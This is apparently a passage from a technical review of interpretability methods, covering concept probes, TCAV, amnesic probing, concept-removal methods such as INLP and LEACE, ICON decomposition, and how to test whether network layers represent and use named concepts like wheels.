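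For a feature with two equally common values, the squared distance between the two groups' average representations is four times the variance the feature explains. Changing the easy feature therefore moves a representation about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as far as changing the hard one. Nearest neighbours will tend to share the easy feature and may well differ in the hard one. The entropy of the principal directions will also depend more on the easy feature. In one of the trained networks, Lampinen and colleagues found that the two largest principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

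The hard feature mattered to the network's answers even though it accounted for only a small share of the variance. Shifting the activations along its direction reversed the network's answers about that feature without changing its other answers, and this took a smaller shift than for the easy feature.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order in which the network learns the features. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Rare features also explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. It can compute XOR as "either but not both" or as "only the first or only the second", and the two methods produce different patterns in the hidden layers.

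Image networks show the same problem, but the dominant feature varies. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object. In the last pooling layer, colour explained the most variance in convolutional networks without residual connections, while shape explained the most in ResNets, although both kinds of network learned colour most easily. When the task was to answer questions about the relations among three objects, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in both kinds. A geometric measure could therefore suggest that one network is organised by colour and another by shape, even though both networks can report both features.

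Comparisons between networks can mislead for the same reason. In the 2025 paper, networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows analytically that two-layer linear networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or have different representations but compute similar functions.

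### What a trend can rule out

Depth trends can still eliminate hypotheses, even though no single measurement identifies its cause. For example, the flat information curve of the i-RevNet, the invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues, shows that a network can generalise without discarding information layer by layer, although the curve doesn't identify any features.

In the toy networks, for example, the last layer has 1 bit of information about the input and 1 bit about the label. All of its information about the input is used to specify the label, so the layer can't also distinguish light backgrounds from dark ones.

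Probe curves can rule out hypotheses about named features. Probes could still read irrelevant features such as texture from the upper layers of Hermann and Lampinen's trained networks, so those layers had not discarded them completely. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* describes units in the top layers of image networks that respond to the orientation of lines but not to complex objects. This is evidence against the idea that late layers hold only high-level content.

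The elimination depends on the quality of the measure. A layer may still hold the information when a probe fails or a binned estimate falls, because the probe may be too weak and the fall may only reflect clustering.

Other knowledge about a network, such as whether it keeps working when random noise disturbs its weights, can narrow the candidates further. Among the networks that Braun and colleagues analysed, those that tolerate such noise have much less freedom in how they represent their inputs and have to use representations specific to the task.

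A hypothesis can fail this kind of test only if it predicts a different curve from its rivals. "The network keeps shape" and "the network keeps colour" predict the same numbers for all 16 pictures of red squares and blue circles, so no trend measured on those pictures can rule out either.

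## Testing whether a layer holds and uses a named concept

To distinguish a network that keeps shape from one that keeps colour, researchers need pictures in which shape and colour vary independently, and a test specifically for one of them. Even then, "this layer represents wheels" can mean three different things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Wheels can be decoded from the layer | A probe detects wheels in new photographs, and does so better than on untrained copies of the network |
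| The layer has a direction specific to wheels | The readout works when wheels appear in unusual places, and does not respond to roads or to cars with hidden wheels |
| The network uses wheels | Changing what the layer holds about wheels, and nothing else, changes the output |

A concept can meet the last condition but not the first, at least when the probe is linear. In the example of two bits and their XOR, a linear probe on the bits extracts no information about the XOR, but the next layer can compute it.

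### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a method that starts from examples of a concept. It is known as TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, it takes six steps:

1. Collect photographs of striped things, and a second set of random photographs.
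2. Record one layer's activations for both sets and train a linear classifier to separate them.
3. Take the vector $v$ at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra photograph $x$, calculate how fast the network's zebra score $h$ changes when the activations $f(x)$ move along $v$. This is the directional derivative $S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$.
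5. Count the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. This is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat everything with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and discard the concept unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on four networks whose cues they knew. They trained the networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a caption at the bottom, and varied how often the captions were wrong from network to network. Accuracy on photographs without captions showed how far each network relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. People who looked at saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

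The caption examples in this test isolated their cue because the researchers had shuffled all the other pixels, but ordinary collections of photographs don't isolate a concept this way. Suppose a layer has one unit for stripes and one for grass, and many of the striped photographs also show grass, so that $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. If the zebra score depends only on grass, its gradient is $(0, 1)$ and $S(x)$ is 0.6 for every photograph. The TCAV score is then 1, although the zebra score doesn't depend on stripes. Repeating the procedure 500 times does not expose the error, because only the random photographs change. Kim and colleagues found that the striped pictures closest to their vector for "CEO" showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits in the examples.

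The concept classifiers decoded colours accurately throughout the network, and objects and people more accurately in higher layers. These results show only how well named concepts can be decoded from each layer, not whether the network uses them.

Each layer also needs its own vector, which complicates comparisons across depth. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers, so TCAV can give conflicting results, and that they can depend on where the concept appears in the image. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compared a concept's direction at the start and end of the layers where it formed, in 29 language models. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.285, whereas estimation error alone would have given about 0.97.

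### Probes that never saw the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much ordinary concept probes depend on things that merely accompany the concept. They used a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from the dataset that Network Dissection uses. For horses, for example, they trained a standard probe on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without. They ran it on further photographs without horses and collected 50 in which it wrongly detected one. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from the 50 original photographs without horses.

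The second probe's training set contained no horses. On average, probes trained this way still detected the real objects with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

Some of this overlap may be harmless. False positives for "horse" could include cows, whose legs and hooves are reasonable evidence of a horse. The two probes also shared their 50 negative photographs, which makes their directions more alike. But an accuracy of about 80% can't show that a probe detects the object rather than its surroundings.

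Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues proposed three other measures. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after they replace the backgrounds of the test photographs with random ones. A linear probe's output is a sum of contributions from each position in the image, and the segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that fall on the object. Augmentation robustness tests whether the readout stays stable when the photograph is flipped, turned grey or otherwise altered in ways that leave the object in place.

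| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Standard, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Trained to match the object's outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained on outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The standard probe is only 5 points better than guessing on new backgrounds. Pasted backgrounds also make odd pictures, and the network's response to them may cause part of the drop. The segmentation score is useful mainly for comparing probes, because a probe that spread its contributions evenly across the picture would score the share of the picture that the object covers. Robustness is the least informative measure. It is 1 minus the average of $|v \cdot \Delta z| / \lVert\Delta z\rVert$, where $\Delta z$ is the change in activations after an alteration. In a layer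 with about 100,000 activations, a random direction would score about 0.997, higher than most of the probes.

Moving the activations along the standard probes' "dog" direction raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes. This difference disappeared in several late layers, where Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect the directions were poorly aligned with the concept. Since probe accuracy generally rises with depth, they warn against using it to choose a layer.

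### Decoding without use

Even a perfectly aligned probe would not show that the network uses the concept. Most direct tests of this use language models. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still read the tense of new sentences from one model trained on this set with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

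Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy was about 63% for both versions, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment, models compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the c well above chance, though their accuracy was lower in smaller models. Similarly, texture remained readable in Hermann and Lampinen's image networks after training on shape.

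Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, looked for use by removing a property from the language model BERT and measuring how well it still predicted words. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe with weights $w$ and deletes its direction from the activations $h$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w.$$

It then trains a new probe on what is left and repeats the step until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. A control experiment deleted the same number of random directions. The intact model predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

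| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

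Probes detected phrase starts more accurately than grammatical relations, but removing phrase-start information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had practically no correlation with the effect of removal. Six properties is a small sample, and the results are not fully comparable because the method deleted 738 directions for grammatical relations but only 36 for phrase starts.

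Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from single layers. When the model had to predict hidden words, probes could read the 12 parts of speech most easily near the output, but removing them did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. When the words were visible, probes could read parts of speech with over 80% accuracy in every layer, but removing them did the most damage at layer 11, a drop of 41 percentage points. How well probes could read a property at each layer was therefore a poor guide to where the model used it.

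### When removal damages something else

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on other features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. A small example shows how. Suppose a layer has one unit for the concept and one for the network's task, and there are four equally common inputs:

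| Concept unit | Task unit | Task unit after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 |
| −3 | 1 | 2 |

The sign of the concept unit always gives the concept, so the probe needs only that unit. But a common type of linear classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points, and weighting both units equally increases that distance from 1 to 1.41. Deleting the probe's direction then subtracts the average of the two units from each. For a network that uses only the sign of the task unit, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, because its output is now at chance on two of the four inputs. Amnesic probing would lead to the wrong conclusion that the network had used the concept.

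Kumar and colleagues found this error in text classifiers built on a language model. They trained the classifiers on data in which a concept never varied, to make sure the classifiers did not use it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradicted each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Repeatedly removing the concept reduced this classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. Deleting random directions as a control would not expose the mistake, because random directions seldom coincide with the task's features.

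Gentler methods help with a different problem, the number of deleted directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiments for three properties. INLP failed the random control for two of them, grammatical relations and the 45 parts of speech, because deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property. Mean projection, which deletes one direction per class based on the class averages, passed for all three. So did LEACE, which provably removes all the information about a property that a linear probe could use.

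The size of the effect also depended on the method. Removing the 12 parts of speech reduced word prediction by 21 percentage points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Even LEACE has to alter correlated features somewhat. To hide a concept from every linear probe, a method must make the average activations with and without the concept equal, which changes any feature whose average differs between the two groups.

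### Correlated concepts in image models

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) took another approach to correlation and tested it on image networks. ICON divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the listed concepts and the correct label, considered together. It first finds the combination of concepts and the direction in the layer that vary together most strongly, subtracts them, and looks for the next pair. When several concepts could explain the same variance within a pair, ICON credits it to the concept with the largest weight. The shares and an unexplained remainder add up to 1, so researchers can compare them between layers.

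Suppose a layer's activations depend only on a patient's sex, and sex has a correlation of 0.5 with income. A linear probe can then explain 25% of the variance in income, even though the layer holds nothing specific to income. ICON assigns all of the layer's variance to sex and none to income.

To test this on real pictures, Rane and colleagues trained ten networks to classify photographs of skin lesions, adding the outline of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures. Among the listed concepts and classes, the lens's share of the output rose from about 0% in the network trained without lenses to 43% in the one trained with lenses on 90% of melanomas. The early layers encoded the lens both in a network trained without lenses and in one trained with lenses on 40% of melanomas. It faded in the later layers of the former but persisted to the output in the latter. This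 trend across layers is far more informative than a probe curve because it concerns a named concept and comes with a comparison network whose training did not reward using that concept.

They then tested the network trained on pictures without lenses on sets of pictures in which lenses and melanoma were increasingly correlated. The linear probe's share for the lens rose to as much as 12%, although the network did not change. ICON's share for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers. In another network, which recognised binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. Retraining on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated reduced the accuracy to 53%, close to chance, which supports ICON's attribution.

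ICON assigns shared variance by a convention, so it can underrate a concept that the network uses alongside a stronger, correlated one. It misses concepts that nobody listed and concepts that the layer encodes nonlinearly, though both add to the unexplained variance. A network can also use a concept that accounts for only a small share of a hidden layer's variance, as the networks of Lampinen and colleagues did with the hard feature.

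### What a changed output shows

ICON only observes a network, so evidence that the network uses a concept has to come from changing its activations. Researchers can delete a direction, push the activations along it, or copy in activations from a different input (activation patching). If the output changes, then the output depends on what they altered. They still have to show that what they altered represents the concept, and that the network depends on it for ordinary inputs. An intervention can produce combinations of activations that no real photograph would, and the network's response to those may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

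An unchanged output is ambiguous as well. If two units both represent "wheel" and the next layer takes the larger value, deleting just one has no effect. Later layers can also restore what an intervention removed. After Elazar and colleagues deleted parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. Those layers may have worked out the parts of speech again from neighbouring words, or made remaining nonlinear traces readable to the probes. Deletions in the second half of the model lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

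*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe's score can depend on different features from those the model uses to predict the next word. It traced which internal features of the language model Gemma-2-2B contributed to a probe's score for toxic text and which contributed to the next word. Deleting the features that contributed only to the probe's score lowered its average from 103 to 41 and never changed the next word. Deleting those that contributed only to the next word changed that word in every case and left the probe's score almost the same.

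The researchers had selected features that belonged to only one group, which makes a clean separation more likely. Deleting the features common to both groups lowered the score by 66 and changed the next word in 38% of cases, so the two processes overlap. They also measured only the next word, and toxicity might affect later text.

### Testing a claim about object parts

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested part of the standard reading of depth trends, that object parts emerge in the middle layers. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, they used photographs in which people had marked 105 kinds of part, and found that AlexNet's filters worked as detectors for only 34 of them. These were mostly large or distinctive parts such as heads, torsos and wheels. The filters missed the rest even after the researchers corrected the position and size of each detection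 and searched for the best combinations of filters.

Part detection improved with depth over the convolutional layers, which fits the idea that parts come after edges better than the idea that they come in the middle. Human judges found that, for a given object class, an average of 7% of the filters responded to one of its parts. Among the roughly nine filters that contributed most to recognising each class, 40% did. This suggests that the network uses some parts, but not that parts make up most of what its filters detect.

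A fuller test could start with wheels and a trained ResNet-50, whose blocks form four groups. If the claim is right, wheels should become readable mainly in the second and third groups, along a direction specific to wheels. If "emerge" also means that the network builds objects out of parts, the network's answer "car" should depend on that direction.

To separate wheels from cars, the photographs should include cars with hidden wheels, wheels on prams and shopping trolleys, and other round things such as plates. They should also include pairs of pictures of the same car, one with the wheels painted over and the other with an equally large patch of bodywork painted over, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting paint.

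The probes would be trained on cars and bicycles and tested on prams and trolleys. The usual controls for a depth trend also apply, especially the same number of activations from the end of every block, untrained copies of the network, and pictures of several sizes.

To test whether the network uses the wheel direction to recognize cars, researchers could take a photograph of a car and replace its activations along that direction with those from a version of the photograph without wheels. If it does, the score for "car" should fall more than it does after changes of the same size along random directions or a direction for bodywork. Scores for classes without wheels should barely change.

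| Result | Conclusion about wheels |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on prams and trolleys peaks in the first group, or rises mainly in the last | The claim is false for this network |
| Untrained copies give the same curve | Training did not produce the trend |
| The probe also responds to cars with hidden wheels | It has found cars, so the claim remains untested |
| The rise moves to another group when the pictures change size | "Middle layers" describes the size of the wheel in pixels |
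| Replacing the wheel activations has no more effect than the controls | There is no evidence of use, but later layers may have compensated |

The first row counts as a refutation only if a probe with a small hidden layer gives the same result, since the middle layers might encode wheels nonlinearly. Wheels are also an easy case, so testing the general claim requires perhaps 20 parts, chosen before anyone looks at the curves, and several separately trained networks. The researchers should decide in advance what counts as failure, such as fewer than half of the parts showing their largest gain in the second and third groups.
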